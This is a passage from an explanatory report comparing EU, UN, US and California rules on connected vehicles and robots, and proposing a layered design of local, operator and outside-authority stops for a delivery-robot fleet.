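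The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Most of the other duties, including secure design and security updates for at least five years in most cases, start on 11 December 2027. The act also covers servers that a product needs for its functions if the manufacturer is responsible for them, so it would address flaws like the missing check on DJI's vacuum servers. It offers much less protection against a policy that behaves dangerously without any security flaw.

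### Rules for cars

Neither EU law covers ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval system. Two UN regulations, in force since January 2021, apply to these vehicles in the EU and many other countries. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars, buses and trucks to comply with both.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for finding, preventing and responding to cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, track which version each vehicle has and get a new or extended approval if an update affects something the authorities had approved. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its old software or go into a safe state. An authority must renew its approval of both of the manufacturer's systems every three years.

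These regulations suit vehicles that receive updates better than a single test does, but they mainly assess the company's procedures. A maker can follow them perfectly and still release a driving policy that misjudges cyclists. They also wouldn't solve Ruter's problem, because Regulation 155 aims to keep intruders out, and the maker is supposed to have access.

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A Commerce Department rule in effect since March 2025 addresses who controls the connection. It bans certain connectivity and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia starting with model year 2027, and connectivity hardware with such links starting with model year 2030. It also restricts sales by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control. But the rule applies only to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it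 doesn't cover a city bus like Yutong's. It also doesn't limit what an American or European maker can do through its own connection.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Published; voluntary in itself | Robots in homes and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Relies heavily on the maker's own account of planned changes |
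| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Dangerous behaviour without a security flaw |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force; required for all new vehicles in the EU | Quality of a learned driving policy; the maker's own power over its vehicles |
| US connected-vehicle rule | In force; software ban from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Heavy vehicles; misuse by permitted makers |
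| California's driverless-car rules | Adopted in April 2026; emergency provisions in force since 1 July | Cars that can't receive or follow an instruction |

### California's emergency instructions

California's rules go further than the others in giving outsiders some power over a fleet. Local emergency officials can close an area to a robotaxi company's cars by sending the company an electronic message, and they decide how long the closure lasts. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates these emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

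The deadline applies to the company's instruction. A car in a traffic jam may need much longer to leave, and a car without a connection won't receive the instruction at all. The company also has to make sure the message is genuine, because a forged one could empty a district of robotaxis or send them all down the same few streets.

Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, by telephone and through a voice link in the car. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The person who answers has to know the car's situation, and remote staff must be able to immobilise it. If the car has a manual override, the company must tell emergency crews how to use it. These requirements combine central and local control, but answering a call within 30 seconds doesn't guarantee that the car will be moved quickly.

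Other parts of the rules are weaker. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but there is no set penalty. The company forwards the notice to the DMV, and the police don't have to send a copy. Inside Global Tech points out that federal vehicle rules might override some of California's design requirements, including the voice link.

A company must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase and write a safety case before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars commercially. The mileage requirement is modest. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a driver no safer than the average human would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The reports that companies file after deployment will therefore provide much better evidence than the test miles.

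### Central or local control

The best argument for central control is that some dangers are visible only from the centre. If an update makes robots fail in five cities, nobody in any one city can see the pattern. A central operator can also protect people where no trained person is present, and can act before a machine reaches a flooded road.

Local control works without a network, reacts faster and limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. A person at the scene can also see things that the sensors miss. But local control is open to misuse. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A prominent stop button on every robotaxi would make this easier, and a stranger could use it to strand a passenger at night.

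Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what happens after a machine stops. Almost anyone can reasonably be allowed to stop a slow delivery robot, because stopping it is nearly always safe. Stopping a car on a motorway can cause harm, so a moving car should pull over under its own control, though a bystander should be able to keep a stationary car from moving. Trust also matters, so Ruter can accept central control by its own staff and still object to a foreign manufacturer having the same power.

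The power to stop a robot can also be separate from the power to restart it or change its behaviour. An intruder who can stop robots can cause a traffic jam, but running people over requires the power to move the robots. A system might therefore let anyone nearby stop a slow robot, but require somebody to check the scene before restarting it and a signed and tested update to change its software.

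### A layered design

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots on pavements around the clock, and a faulty update makes each one hit a pedestrian about once every 2,000 hours. The fleet would then have a collision about every two hours. A stop button on each robot can keep a collision from getting worse, but it doesn't stop the other robots. If technicians had to visit all the robots over five days, there would be about 30 more collisions before they finished. If the operator halted the fleet remotely an hour after the first collision, the expected number of further collisions would be 0.5. With a delay of almost three hours, like OpenAI's in September, it would be about 1.4.

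The company therefore needs both kinds of stop, with different limits on each:

1. Local stop. A button cuts the power to the wheels through a circuit that no update or remote command can disable. It affects only that robot, and releasing the button doesn't restart it.
2. Loss of contact. A robot that hasn't heard from the back end for a few minutes finishes crossing the road, moves to the side of the pavement and waits there. This onboard routine also has to work when all 1,000 robots lose contact together.
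3. Operator halt. One member of staff can stop up to 50 robots at once, chosen by area or software version. Stopping more requires a second person, or an automatic alarm based on collisions reported by several robots.
4. Outside authority. Fire and police officials can close an area to the robots through an authenticated message, but can't steer them or change their software.

The limit of 50 is a compromise between containing a mistake and responding quickly to a real emergency. The second person should approve through a separate system, because an intruder who took over a shared login system could give both approvals.

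Every command goes into a log with the time, the sender, the reason, the robots it was meant for and what each of them did. For advice from a remote assistant, the log should also include the pictures the assistant saw, because advice that proved wrong may have been reasonable if the camera was blocked. The company should send a copy of the log to an independent custodian as events happen, so that neither an intruder nor the company can change it unnoticed. These records will include images of passers-by, which is a reason to restrict access and delete them after a fixed period.

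The company can use the log to find out who gave an order, but it has to decide beforehand who is responsible for giving it. On each shift, one named person should be responsible for halting robots when an alarm comes in, without first asking a manager who worries about late deliveries. The company should also practise stopping a few robots in service, with the network connected and with it cut, since OpenAI discovered during a real incident that its automatic shutdown didn't work.
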